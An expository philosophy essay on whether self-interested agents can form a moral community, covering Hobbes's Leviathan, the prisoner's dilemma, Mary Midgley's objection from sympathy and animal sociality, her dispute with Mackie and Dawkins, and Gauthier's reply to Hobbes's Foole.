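# Can self-interested agents form a moral community? Midgley's objection to the social contract and the replies to it

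## Hobbes's bargain and the terms of the dispute

Social contract theorists try to justify political authority, and sometimes morality itself, by appealing to an agreement among the people who live under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) defines the theory as a method of asking which arrangements rational, free and equal persons would agree to under suitable conditions. Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher who lived through the civil war of the 1640s, gave the theory an early and uncompromising form in *Leviathan* (1651). He started with people who fear one another and want to stay alive, and tried to derive law, justice and the duty to keep one's word from those motives.

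Philosophers still disagree about whether self-interested agents could form a moral community, meaning agents who hold one another to common moral standards, together with any others to whom they owe consideration under those standards. The British philosopher Mary Midgley argued that they could not, because fear alone, without active sympathy, could never have produced a common morality. Her essay "The Origin of Ethics" opens Peter Singer's *A Companion to Ethics* (1993, first published 1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, Hobbes's chief concern was the political question of how people can live together in peace. But he also called his rules of peace "the true and only moral philosophy", so it is fair to read him as offering an account of morality too.

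### From rough equality to war

Hobbes began his argument in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* with physical equality. He granted that some people are stronger or quicker than others but thought the differences too small to matter, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He found minds more equal still, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. As somewhat mischievous proof, he noted that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most people, and he took this contentment with one's own share as a sign that wisdom is equally distributed.

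People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. So anyone who plants, builds or holds a good piece of land must expect others to come in force and take it, and perhaps his life or liberty too. A successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one. Hobbes called this distrust "diffidence". The most reasonable protection against it is "anticipation", which means striking first to master as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until no one left is strong enough to be a danger.

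For this step, Hobbes needed to suppose only that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live "at ease within modest bounds", but they cannot hold out for long against neighbours who keep growing stronger if they only defend themselves, so they have to expand too. People also fight for glory, over a word or a smile that they take as a slight. Hobbes even claimed that people get no pleasure from company, and a good deal of grief, where no power can overawe them all. Anyone who thinks human beings are naturally sociable will want to dispute that claim.

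The result is war of every man against every man. Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days more than any particular shower. People are likewise at war whenever they know one another to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. Nobody farms or builds under that threat, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. Nothing can be unjust either, since Hobbes held that injustice requires law and law requires a common power.

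Hobbes reminded readers who doubted his picture of the state of nature that they lock their doors at night, and their chests even at home, in a country with laws and armed officers. He believed that it was "never generally so, over all the world", though he asserted, citing no evidence, that many peoples in America lived that way. His better examples were civil wars and kings, who watch each other across their frontiers like gladiators.

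### Laws of nature and the sovereign

Fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one incline people to look for a way out. They can then work out the terms by reasoning. Hobbes called these terms laws of nature and derived them in chapters 14 and 15, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* and *Of Other Laws of Nature*. A law of nature in his sense is a rule that anyone can find by reasoning and that forbids a person to do what destroys his own life.

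In Hobbes's state of war, each person may use whatever he judges helpful to his survival, so everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". Nobody is safe while that right lasts. The fundamental law is therefore to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. From this Hobbes derived the rule that each person should give up the right to all things, provided that others do so too, and be content with as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Giving up the right is useless if people go back on it, so a further law requires them to keep their covenants, which are agreements in which at least one party must trust the other to perform later. Hobbes defines injustice as the failure to keep a valid covenant.

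Hobbes adds further laws, among them gratitude, pardon and a ban on showing contempt. Another requires people to acknowledge each other as equals by nature. Hobbes argues that if people are equal, they should admit it, and if they are not, those who *think* themselves equal will still make peace only on equal terms, so the others must concede equality anyway. This argument bears on the later dispute because it treats equality as a condition of peace, whether or not anyone deserves it.

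All these laws bind a person to want them in force, but they bind him to act on them only when he has security that others will do the same. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would, in Hobbes's phrase, make himself a prey to others. Whoever keeps his side of a covenant first takes an unreasonable risk, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Hobbes could think of only two things that might strengthen them. One was pride in not needing to break one's word, which he thought too rare to rely on, and the other was fear.

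Hobbes therefore argues that people need a power they fear to make them keep their agreements. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he wrote in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. A small alliance can't protect its members, because a few extra men on the other side can beat it, and a large crowd will soon quarrel if each person follows his own judgment. Each person must instead agree with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign then commands enough combined strength to frighten everyone into keeping the peace.

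Hobbes anticipated the objection that bees and ants live together without government. He replied that among such creatures the common good does not differ from the private, while human beings compete for honour, and many think themselves fitter to rule than their rulers. Unlike the natural agreement of bees, he argued, human agreement comes "by covenant only, which is artificial", and needs a power to maintain it.

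### The same problem as a game

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple game-theoretic model of this predicament. In an early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Tanya and Cinque have been arrested for robbing a bank and put in separate cells. Each cares much more about personal freedom than about the other's welfare. A prosecutor lets each choose between confessing and staying silent. Staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice and confessing is defecting, and these moves can also represent keeping and breaking a covenant. The payoffs can be set at 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for being cheated.

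| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 2, other 2 | you 0, other 3 |
| **You defect** | you 3, other 1 − 1 = 0 | you 1, other 1 |

A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, in both the upper-right and lower-left cells. If the other player cooperates, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. You do better by defecting in either case, so you don't need to guess what the other player will do. The other player can reason the same way, and you then get 1 each when you could have had 2.

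It makes no difference if one party moves first, as in Hobbes's covenants. Once A has performed, B compares 2 for performing with 3 for cheating. A foresees this and holds back. (Hobbes denied that B would be reasonable to cheat at that point, in his answer to a "fool" who would break covenants whenever it pays, and David Gauthier's modern theory returns to that argument.)

If the sovereign fines every defector *f*, cheating a cooperator yields 3 − *f*, against 2 for cooperating, and defecting on a defector yields 1 − *f*, against 0 for cooperating. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better move in both cases. This matches Hobbes's requirement of a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach".

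Concern for the other player would also make cooperation the better choice. If the payoffs measure each player's own good, and each gives the other's good a weight *w* relative to their own, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases once *w* is greater than one half. The exact threshold depends on these particular numbers, but the basic dilemma does not. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* takes the payoffs to show only the order of a player's preferences, not their strength.

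The model does not fit Hobbes perfectly. The people he describes as content with modest bounds would presumably rather live at peace with a peaceful neighbour than rob him. They attack because they cannot tell which of their neighbours are conquerors. Their problem is a lack of assurance, which something milder than an absolute sovereign might provide.

### Four questions about morality

Midgley began her essay by saying that "Where does ethics come from?" combines a question of historical fact with one about authority. The dispute over the contract is also about what moves people to follow moral rules and who belongs to the community that the rules protect. A contract is much better suited to answering some of these questions than others.

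The social contract is weakest as an account of how morality arose. In *Evolution, Morality and the Fabric of Society*, Thompson borrows the philosopher Brian Skyrms's distinction between two traditions. Theorists in the first ask what contract rational people would make in a state of nature, while those in the second ask how the unwritten contract that people already live by could have evolved. Thompson, who belongs to the second, cites evidence that humans have always lived in groups and argues that cooperation among animals long predates any capacity for rational bargaining. If he is right, morality did not begin with a reluctant bargain between solitary adults. But that does little harm to a theorist who, like Hobbes, never relied on the story as general history.

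A contract has most to offer as a way of justifying morality, but even here the old version had a serious flaw. Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher whose chapter on the social contract tradition appears in the same volume as Midgley's, pointed out that nobody ever signed such a contract, and that "a hypothetical promise is no promise at all". He also repeated David Hume's question of why we are bound to keep our word. According to Kymlicka, modern theorists have therefore stopped treating the contract as a promise and instead use it to identify conventions that serve the interests of everyone concerned. A convention is a regular pattern of conduct that each person follows because the others do. Many philosophers would add that explaining where a moral value came from does not justify it. Thompson reports that this view is widespread but rejects it, since he wants evolution to both explain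 and justify moral values.

Proving that a rule benefits everyone may not motivate a particular person to follow it. Hobbes filled this gap with fear of punishment. To explain motive, a contract theorist must also claim that people actually act on the reasons for which they would have agreed. Theorists who offer the contract purely as a justification do not need this claim. Evidence that decent people act from friendship or compassion therefore counts against the contract as an account of what motivates people, but not obviously against it as a justification.

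A contract theory's account of moral rules also tends to determine who belongs to the moral community. If the rules are whatever the parties would agree to, the natural members are those who can make an agreement and whose agreement the others have reason to want. Hobbes ruled out covenants with "brute beasts" because they do not understand our speech and so cannot accept or transfer a right. Since he defined injustice as breach of covenant, it follows that nobody can treat an animal unjustly. One of the main disputes is whether this conclusion is true or shows a defect in the theory.

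### Egoists, sympathisers and members

An egoist is an agent whose only ultimate aim is its own good. Gauthier's bargainers satisfy a weaker condition, non-tuism, which means that they are not concerned with the interests of the people they are dealing with. A mother who sells her car for the highest price she can get, to pay for her daughter's schooling, is not an egoist, but she may be non-tuistic towards the buyer. Hobbes wrote that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that scholars now widely reject the once dominant reading on which psychological egoism is the foundation of his moral theory. His explanation of how war arises arguably does not require egoism, since parents who love their children also have reason to strike first at a dangerous stranger.

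Sympathy here means being moved by another's joy or suffering and caring about it. (Hume used the word more technically, for the passing of feelings from one person to another.) Empathy means grasping or simulating another's state of mind, which need not involve caring about them. A confidence trickster who senses how lonely a widow is, and uses that to empty her savings account, has empathy but no sympathy. Sociability is a natural disposition to seek, enjoy and trust the company of others. A sociable person can still be indifferent when a dinner guest goes home in tears. One of Hobbes's laws of nature requires people to be "sociable", but he meant accommodating oneself to others for the sake of peace, which someone who doesn't enjoy company could do.

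A moral agent is a being that can have duties and that others can hold responsible for breaking them. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe duties for its own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a patient, because its parents owe it food and care but nobody holds it responsible for what it does. A theory may explain well how agents come to have duties to one another without explaining why anyone has duties to babies.

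Contract theories divide into two families, which Kymlicka traced to two ideas of natural equality. Contractarianism, the view of Hobbes and Gauthier, starts from equality of power. Because people can harm one another about equally, each gains by accepting rules that restrain everyone, and the moral rules are those that self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. Contractualism, which Kymlicka called "Kantian contractarianism", starts from equality of moral status. Its moral rules are those that one can justify to each person as an equal, whatever power that person has. T. M. Scanlon's theory is a leading example. Contractarians hope to derive morality from non-moral premises, but they have to accept that the restraints may lapse where power is very unequal. Contractualists protect the weak from the outset, but they do so by assuming that each person matters equally, which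 is much of what Hobbes thought people had to bargain for.

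## Midgley's argument that fear cannot produce a common morality

Midgley thought that the way Hobbes posed the problem made morality inexplicable. His followers ask how an original society of egoists came to accept rules that required consideration for others. She replied that there was never any such society. She reached this view through ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In *Beast and Man* (1978), she argued that human beings, like other animals, have an inherited nature, and that it is neither blank nor simply brutal. In "The Origin of Ethics" she used this account of human nature to argue against the social contract.

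The chapter is only about ten pages long and mixes argument with a good deal of polemic. In order, its steps are roughly these:

1. A society of perfectly consistent, prudent egoists might invent institutions of mutual insurance that look like many of ours.
2. Real people are not prudent or consistent enough for calculation to explain even the moderate amount of decent conduct that we find.
3. People who try to behave decently often act from friendship, compassion, gratitude and other motives that respond directly to the claims of others.
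4. So morality, as it exists anywhere, does not arise only from calculating self-interest (from 2 and 3).
5. Other social animals cannot calculate their way into a society. They live together because they like and trust one another, and human beings resemble them in this.
6. These social affections conflict with one another and with other strong motives. Creatures that remember and reflect need lasting priorities to settle the conflicts.
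7. So morality grew out of social affections, which intelligence organised into rules (from 5 and 6).
8. A culture needs common standards, ideals and priorities. These rest on shared joys and sorrows, and they require active sympathy.
9. Egoists who merely fear one another have no active sympathy.
10. So they could never produce a culture or a common morality (from 8 and 9).
11. Morality also needs a willingness and a capacity to look for shared solutions to conflicts, and only naturally social beings have these.
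12. So morality can occur only among naturally social beings (from 11).

Midgley does not spell out the ninth step or the second half of the eleventh, but she needs both to reach her conclusions.

### Prudence and other motives

Midgley concedes a lot in the first step. Her careful egoists could presumably have courts, sickness funds and a police force. She adds that they would avoid many of the atrocities that real people commit, because rashness and folly make the effects of our vices worse. But she denies that actual morality comes *only* from calculation. Someone who holds that self-interest is one source of morality among several can agree with her so far.

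Her first reason is that people are too careless about their long-term interest. Someone who finds a wallet and posts it back to its owner has not usually estimated the chance of a reward, and most people misjudge much simpler questions about their own good, such as whether to have another drink. If decency depended on long-range prudence, there ought to be less of it than there is. Hobbes has a fair answer. He never expected people to serve their long-term interest unaided, which is why he gave the sovereign the power to punish, and it takes very little foresight to fear punishment. But that answer covers only conduct that the authorities are likely to find out about, and nobody would have known if the finder had kept the wallet.

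Her second reason is that people who behave decently are often moved by something else, such as loyalty, family affection or a sense of justice. She claims that egoist theorists such as Hobbes sometimes dismiss these motives as empty names. But she finds it hard to see how anyone could have invented names for motives that nobody had, or how those names could have come into common use. She finds it even more puzzling that anyone could have successfully pretended to have such motives.

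This argument is too quick as it stands, because languages are full of names for things that don't exist. "Witch" was in common use for centuries, and people have convinced whole villages that they were possessed by demons. The argument is stronger for motives, because speakers know at least some of them at first hand. If nobody had ever felt pity, it is hard to say what would have prompted the word, or why a swindler would gain anything by faking the feeling. Midgley's argument therefore makes it very unlikely that compassion is a fiction. It does not show how often people act from compassion, and they may well flatter themselves about that.

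An egoist can reply that people help their friends because helping satisfies *them*. Midgley had already answered this in her 1979 article *Gene-juggling* with an argument from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher. Butler granted that every affection, and the pleasure of gratifying it, belongs to the person who has it. But if that makes an action self-love, then every possible action is self-love, and the word no longer distinguishes one motive from another. We would then need new words for the difference between a cool calculation of advantage and an act of friendship or revenge by which someone "runs upon certain ruin". Midgley added that altruism means acting for another's benefit and doesn't require any disadvantage to oneself. So a father can enjoy teaching his daughter to swim without being selfish.

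### Darwin's account of conscience

Midgley looked to other social animals for a source of morality other than calculation. Wolves, beavers and jackdaws cannot calculate as the contract story requires, yet they hunt and build together and defend one another. Animals of many species go without food to feed their young, and in well-attested cases strong animals have died defending weak ones. Midgley concluded that social animals can live together "simply because they are naturally disposed to love and trust one another".

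She also appealed to the interdependence of living things, but this part of her case is weaker. She argued that plants depend on the animals that eat them, and those animals depend on their predators, so there cannot have been a natural war of all against all. That may be true, but grass and cattle benefit each other without either caring about the other. Midgley herself insisted that organisms can compete without competitive motives, and by the same reasoning they can cooperate without friendly ones. The evidence about ecosystems therefore doesn't bear on sympathy, unlike the evidence about parental care and friendship.

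Affection alone does not make rules. Midgley turned to Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871, misdated to 1859 in her list of references) to explain how rules arise. Darwin noticed that parent swallows will desert their young when the flock migrates, even after feeding them devotedly for weeks. The urge to migrate is violent but short, while parental feeling is weaker at any one moment but lasts much longer and lies deeper in the character. The swallow seems to leave without hesitation, but an animal with a longer memory and a more active imagination could not do so without an agonising conflict.

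The same thing happens on a smaller scale to a man who stays at a party when he had promised to visit his sick sister. At ten in the evening, the party is more attractive. By the next morning that attraction has gone, but he still cares about his sister and regrets not visiting her. Darwin thought that intelligent creatures with many such memories would make rules to protect the milder but more persistent feelings, because breaking those rules leads to longer and more painful remorse. He traced the force of "the imperious word *ought*" to this clash of feelings, and thought that any animal with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as well developed as ours.

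Midgley suggests that the affections are to morality what natural curiosity is to science. They supply the raw material and a rough direction, which intelligence and speech then develop. To the objection that animal affection is too narrow to be the source of morality, because it favours close kin and those who return favours, she replies that human morality has the same biases. Parents commonly give less to the very poor in a year than they spend on toys, and nobody thinks them monsters, though people would think so of parents who cared no more for their own children than for any others. Human beings also regard returning a favour as gratitude for past kindness rather than insurance against future need. A grateful person, for example, still visits a dying benefactor who will never be able to help again. Intelligence gradually widens these narrow feelings, but Midgley denies that it could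 replace them.

Darwin's swallow does not fully explain a common morality, because remorse is private and a creature could settle its own conflicts by rules that it never applied to others. Midgley partly addressed this problem in *The Ethical Primate* (1994). According to Blumenau's 1996 review, *Ethics and Evolution*, she argued that human beings can enter imaginatively into the feelings of others and care what others think of them. In her view, they feel guilty when they go against their deeper feelings, and they judge other people who do the same. They also want some control over their conflicting emotions because they value the freedom it gives them, so the evolutionary advantage of having rules does not fully explain this desire. Judging and being open to judgment are much closer to what a moral community needs than remorse alone.

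A second difficulty concerns the content of the rules. Friendly feelings are not the only ones that last. Darwin admitted in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874) that hatred is "a highly persistent feeling", and a man can regret for thirty years that he failed to take revenge. Darwin also did not think that every social species would reach the same morality. He wrote that if human beings grew up exactly as hive-bees do, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Such people would still have a conscience, so the example is consistent with his account of how conscience arises. But it implies that the step from social instincts to the Golden Rule depends on which instincts a species has. Midgley asks whether there could be a morality that reversed our own virtues and vices. She answers that human cultures, though varied, have deep elements in common,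 and that consideration for others is a central one.

### Three claims of rising strength

The chapter matters to contract theory because of a passage in the ninth of its ten short parts. Midgley says there that the "mere mutual terror of co-existing egoistic solitaries" could certainly never produce a culture, and that the common standards, ideals, tastes and priorities behind a common morality "all require active sympathy". This goes well beyond the evidence about wolves and swallows. She makes three different claims, each harder to support than the one before.

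Midgley's most modest claim is that human morality did not arise from egoism. She supports it with people's actual motives, the behaviour of other social species, and the observation that people in small hunter-gatherer societies grow up mostly among their own kin. This is a good case, and few contract theorists would contest it. But it concerns the history of one species, and does not show that self-interested agents could never form a common morality, just as the fact that human beings very probably learned to count on their fingers does not show that arithmetic is impossible for a creature without fingers.

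Midgley's bolder claim is that no culture could arise from egoists who merely fear one another. Historical evidence cannot establish this, so she relies on what we can imagine. She asks whether a culture could exist without the sympathy that the Golden Rule makes general, and suggests that we would struggle to see why we should call it a culture. This is partly a point about the meaning of the word "culture". Her statement that common standards require sympathy is false if taken literally. Drivers who care nothing for each other have an excellent reason to keep to the same side of the road, and merchants who detest each other still need to agree on the weight of a pound.

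Midgley's concession that prudent egoists could run institutions such as mutual insurance also creates a problem for her argument. Mutual insurance depends on common standards about who must pay, what counts as a loss and who decides. If prudent egoists could run it, then some common standards don't require sympathy. Midgley can avoid the contradiction by stressing the word "mere". Her argument then applies only to terrified solitaries who can do nothing but fear each other, and she may well be right about them. But it doesn't show that *prudent* egoists, the ones who interest Gauthier, could have no common morality.

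A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. People who share a moral standard object when someone breaks it, even if they are not the victims. In *Gene-juggling* Midgley argued that the readiness to hit back after an injury is one source of justice, but that it can develop into justice only once it becomes "vicarious", meaning that an animal will also act on behalf of others. She cited John Stuart Mill, who traced the sentiment of justice to the desire to retaliate for a hurt to oneself "or to those with whom one sympathizes". Suppose an egoist sees a thief rob a traveller whom neither of them will meet again, and the thief is about to leave the district for good. The egoist has no reason of his own to interfere, or even to mind. A society of such people might have rules and enforce them when doing so benefited them, but none of them would resent a wrong simply because someone had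 been wronged.

A contractarian can reply that egoists would agree in advance to punish all thieves, since each of them is safer if the others are willing to do so. But once a theft has happened, an egoist might have no reason to do his part, since he would take some risk and gain nothing. Hobbes introduced the sovereign to solve this same problem of compliance. Midgley's argument shows that sympathy would help to solve it, but not that sympathy is necessary, because the only alternatives she examines in the chapter are fear and calculation.

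Midgley's most ambitious claim is that morality can occur only among naturally social beings, though she says only that this "seems" to be so and that language is similar. The claim excludes unsociable beings even if they are not egoists. A hermit, for example, may dislike company and still pay his debts because he believes he owes them. Midgley could reply that he is a weak counterexample, because he grew up among other people and inherited the feelings of a social species. A solitary species would be a better test. Most octopuses live alone and never know their parents. If they became as intelligent as human beings and began to get in each other's way, Midgley would expect them to lack any wish for a shared solution, while Hobbes would say that danger would soon give them one. Neither answer rests on evidence. The word "naturally" raises a further difficulty, because Midgley offers no reason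 why a creature could not become sociable without inheriting the trait.

### The dispute with Mackie and Dawkins

Midgley had argued about some of these issues twelve years earlier. The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that natural selection works on genes, and that animals behave in ways that helped their ancestors' genes get copied. Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, recommended the book to other moral philosophers and discussed one of its examples at length.

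In the example, birds suffer from dangerous ticks. A bird can remove ticks from most of its body but needs another bird to clean the top of its head. Dawkins imagined three inherited strategies. A Sucker grooms every bird that needs it. A Cheat accepts grooming and never returns it. A Grudger grooms strangers and birds that have groomed it before, but refuses any bird that has cheated it. If there are only Suckers and Cheats, the Cheats do better because they spend no time grooming others. They take over the population, even though the ticks may then destroy it. If there are enough Grudgers from the start, the Cheats drive the Suckers to extinction, run short of birds to exploit and die out themselves. Cheat and Grudger are therefore both evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning that each, once common enough, can persist indefinitely against the alternatives.

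Mackie added that if the birds live in isolated regions, some regions will end up with only Cheats and others with only Grudgers. The ticks may then kill off the Cheat populations, and Grudgers can move into the empty territory. He considered this a real, though exceptional, case of natural selection between groups. He remarked that a Grudger is "rather like you and me", and that Suckers are like saints who return good for evil and so help the Cheats survive. This, he wrote, seemed to support Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality. But he warned that there is no simple transition from "is" to "ought", and that one cannot simply apply conclusions from biological models to human life.

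Midgley was furious because she took Dawkins to be claiming that human emotional nature is exclusively self-interested, and Mackie to be welcoming a biological argument for egoism. She replied that most animal altruism is care of the young, who in most species will never repay it. "Altruism is transitive long before it is reciprocal", she wrote, meaning that parents pass help on to their children well before anyone thinks of returning it. A strict Grudger would have to regard his employer as his best friend and his children as enemies. Calculation came very late in evolution, and she thought emotion had held societies together long before that. She also cited Jane Goodall's observation that chimpanzees usually seek reconciliation after an attack, whereas a Grudger would stay resentful.

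Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied with equal heat that Midgley had misread a definition. Biologists call behaviour selfish if it raises the animal's own chances of survival and lowers another's, whatever the motive. By this definition, he might call an oak tree altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared the saplings nearby. Dawkins said that he disapproved of egoism and doubted that human emotional nature was fundamentally selfish. He also complained that Midgley had attacked Mackie's "little aside about Nietzsche" and missed Mackie's suggestion about groups, which Dawkins thought might be an important contribution to biology. Mackie (1981), in *Genes and Egoism*, answered her in the same issue of the journal.

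Midgley conceded points to both of them, though more to Mackie. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her impatient tone and said she should have put her objections more clearly. She described Mackie's article as chiefly a "very fair and sympathetic exposition" of Dawkins, and accepted that Mackie had drawn modest conclusions and avoided psychological egoism. Mackie had died in December 1981, and she regretted the delay in her reply. She still objected to the word "selfish". She argued that its ordinary meaning centres on motive, so readers will hear a claim about motives however often a writer repeats the technical definition. She feared that such language would revive Social Darwinism, the belief that evolution endorses a ruthless struggle between individuals.

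Later critics have mostly sided with Dawkins on the main point. Stangroom, in *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, argues that Midgley confused selfish genes with selfish individuals, when one of the main lessons of Dawkins's book is that selfish genes can explain altruistic animals. That seems right, since a gene that makes parents devoted to their young can spread because of that devotion, and the devotion is still real. But this correction supports the case Midgley made in 1991. If natural selection can produce animals that truly care for others, Darwin's theory doesn't imply that human beings must be egoists underneath. By then she had come to describe the trouble with sociobiology as "really one of wording", and she used kin selection to explain why affection for one's own young is so strong.

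Another of Dawkins's examples is harder to reconcile with Midgley's argument. Large fish visit small cleaner-fish, which eat the parasites off their skin and even swim into their mouths. The large fish could easily swallow the cleaners but usually don't. Dawkins pointed out that this exchange needs neither calculation nor a memory of past favours, because each fish keeps returning to the same place and the large fish benefit from sparing the cleaners. It does not obviously need affection either. So an animal's inability to calculate does not show that liking and trust explain its cooperation, although Midgley tended to assume that it does. For wolves or chimpanzees, she needs direct evidence of affection, such as the misery of an animal kept alone.

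The Grudgers also test her bolder claim, because they cooperate stably even though the model gives them no sympathy. Midgley objected that no real animal behaves like that, but an imaginary animal can still test a claim about what egoists *could* produce. A more relevant limitation is that a Grudger remembers only the wrongs done to itself. It will groom a Cheat that has exploited every other bird in the flock if the two have not met before. Grudgers therefore reciprocate, but they do not yet hold one another to a common standard.

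### Was Hobbes an egoist?

Midgley's charge that Hobbes treated kind motives as empty names is hard to reconcile with *Leviathan*. In chapter 6, Hobbes defines benevolence as "desire of good to another" and says that it is called good nature when it extends to people in general. In chapter 30, he ranks the things that people hold dearest. Their own life and limbs come first, followed in most people by things that concern "conjugal affection", and then by riches. This ranking suggests that he thought such affection was real.

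Other passages support reading Hobbes as an egoist. He says that every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, and he defines pity as grief for another's calamity that arises from imagining the same calamity happening to oneself. In an earlier work, *The Elements of Law*, he explained charity by saying that nothing gives a man better proof of his own power than finding he can satisfy other people's desires as well as his own. Butler attacked that account of charity, which has done a lot to establish Hobbes's reputation as an egoist.

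Bernard Gert, a philosopher who edited Hobbes, argued that Hobbes's statement about voluntary acts is much weaker than it looks. Hobbes says that each person calls "good" whatever he desires. If so, a mother who wants her child to be well is seeking a good to herself simply because she wants it, so the statement rules out no motive. Gregory Kavka preferred to call Hobbes a *predominant* egoist, meaning that Hobbes thought self-interest outweighs concern for others in most people most of the time. This reading fits the list in chapter 30 rather well, and it is all that Hobbes needs for his argument about war.

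The biographer John Aubrey, who knew Hobbes, tells a story that shows why the question is so hard to settle. Hobbes gave sixpence to an infirm old man in the Strand, and a clergyman asked whether he would have done so without Christ's command. He said that he would, because the old man's misery had given him pain, and relieving the old man relieved him too. This sounds like an egoist's explanation. But Hobbes would have felt no pain if the old man's condition had meant nothing to him, and Butler's argument applies exactly here. The relief was Hobbes's own, and yet what he had wanted was for the old man to be better off. (If he had wanted only to stop the pain, he could have crossed the road.)

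"Mere mutual terror" is also an unfair description of why Hobbes's people make peace, since they hope for a comfortable life as well as fearing death. They are not strictly solitary either, since Hobbes thought that the American peoples he cited had no government beyond that of small families. The remaining charge is that he lists benevolence among the passions but derives the laws of nature without it. He probably left it out because he wanted rules that would hold among strangers and enemies, where he could not rely on benevolence. Midgley thought that this omission had lasting effects. In *The Solitary Self: Darwin and the Selfish Gene* (2010), she again contrasted Darwin's view of human beings as social animals with the view, put forward by others in his name, that they are isolated and selfish individuals.

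### Origins and justification

Even if Midgley is right about where morality came from, it is not obvious what follows about whether anyone should obey it. She ends her chapter by warning against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of equating a thing with its source, and gives the example "that flower is really only organized dirt". She was thinking of people who conclude that human morality is nothing more than animal impulse, but contractarians can use the warning too. If a rule against theft grew out of parental affection, the best reason to keep it may still be that everyone gains, and Gauthier can accept her whole history of the affections without giving up that reason.

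Midgley's argument does bear on justification at one point. Some contractarians say that rules must be justified by self-interest because people ultimately have no other motive. Evidence of other motives counts directly against this factual premise. A contractarian can avoid the problem by treating the egoist as a test case, on the ground that a rule even an egoist has reason to accept has a very secure justification. Evidence of human kindness does not count against that version. Only Midgley's stronger claims could, because if people without sympathy cannot have a common morality at all, then whatever the bargainers agree to is not a common morality.

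Midgley's own answer to the question of authority is closer to Hobbes's than one might expect. She says that people need rules of priority to avoid "helpless, conflict-torn confusion", and Darwin adds that those who follow the social feelings escape long remorse. Both are benefits to the person who obeys. Midgley could rightly reply, with Butler, that people feel remorse only because they already care about others, but this leaves her with little to offer a man who has deserted his children and feels no remorse, whereas Hobbes can at least threaten him with punishment.

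Kant would say that both looked for the authority of moral rules in the wrong place, since he held that it comes from reason. Midgley complained in *The Ethical Primate* that Kant had taken an emotional background for granted without noticing it. Blumenau thinks this complaint is unfair. He says Kant denied that moral rules are based on feeling but knew very well that feeling gives them their exceptional strength. If that distinction is sound, a person could accept everything Midgley says about why moral rules have such a hold on us and still need to find the reason to obey them elsewhere.

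## Gauthier's case that keeping agreements is rational

Neither Midgley nor Darwin has much to offer a man who breaks his word and feels no remorse. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to give such a man a reason to keep his word. He argued that people who take no interest in one another would still find it rational to agree on fair rules and keep them, even when nobody could punish a breach. Hobbes thought they would need a sovereign to frighten them into keeping their agreements. If Gauthier is right, prudent people without sympathy could trust one another, as well as having courts and sickness funds.

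### The Foole

Gauthier took his problem from chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes answers a critic he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would serve him better. Suppose two farmers have agreed to help each other with the harvest. One has already spent a week in his neighbour's fields, and the neighbour's barn is now full. The Foole would ask what reason the neighbour has to return the work.

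Hobbes replied that cheating would be a bad risk. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, reads him as arguing that nobody survives in a state of war without allies, and that allies will expel or refuse a man who breaks his covenants. He may get away with it for a time, but only because others have misjudged him, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their mistakes. If he would lose more by being expelled than he would gain by cheating, he does better to keep his word. The threat of expulsion has the same effect on his choice as the sovereign's fine.

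Gauthier thought that Hobbes's reply failed to refute the Foole, who can accept it and still cheat whenever he is confident that nobody will find out. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation will short-change a tourist who is running for a train. In Gauthier's view, a person like this "exhibits no real constraint", because he is only taking a longer view of his own interest than a cruder cheat would. Gauthier complained that Hobbes never made the claim he needed, which is that keeping a covenant is rational even when it brings no benefit, provided that one benefits from being *disposed* to keep it.

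Gauthier also thought the sovereign a wasteful solution. People who could keep their agreements without a sovereign would not have to maintain one or give up nearly all their rights, as Hobbes required. Zenzinger points out that this is an objection only if such an arrangement is possible, and Hobbes would deny that it is. Hobbes could also say that it doesn't matter why people keep their covenants as long as they keep them. So Gauthier has to describe people who would keep their agreements unsupervised, and show that it is in a person's interest to be one of them.

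### Constrained maximization

A *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever will best satisfy his own preferences, given what he expects others to do. The Foole is one, and Gauthier thought that Hobbes's more far-sighted citizen was another. A *constrained maximizer* keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial plan whenever she expects enough others to keep to it that she will gain, even if she could gain more by cheating. With people she expects to cheat, she pursues her own interests as ruthlessly as a straightforward maximizer would.

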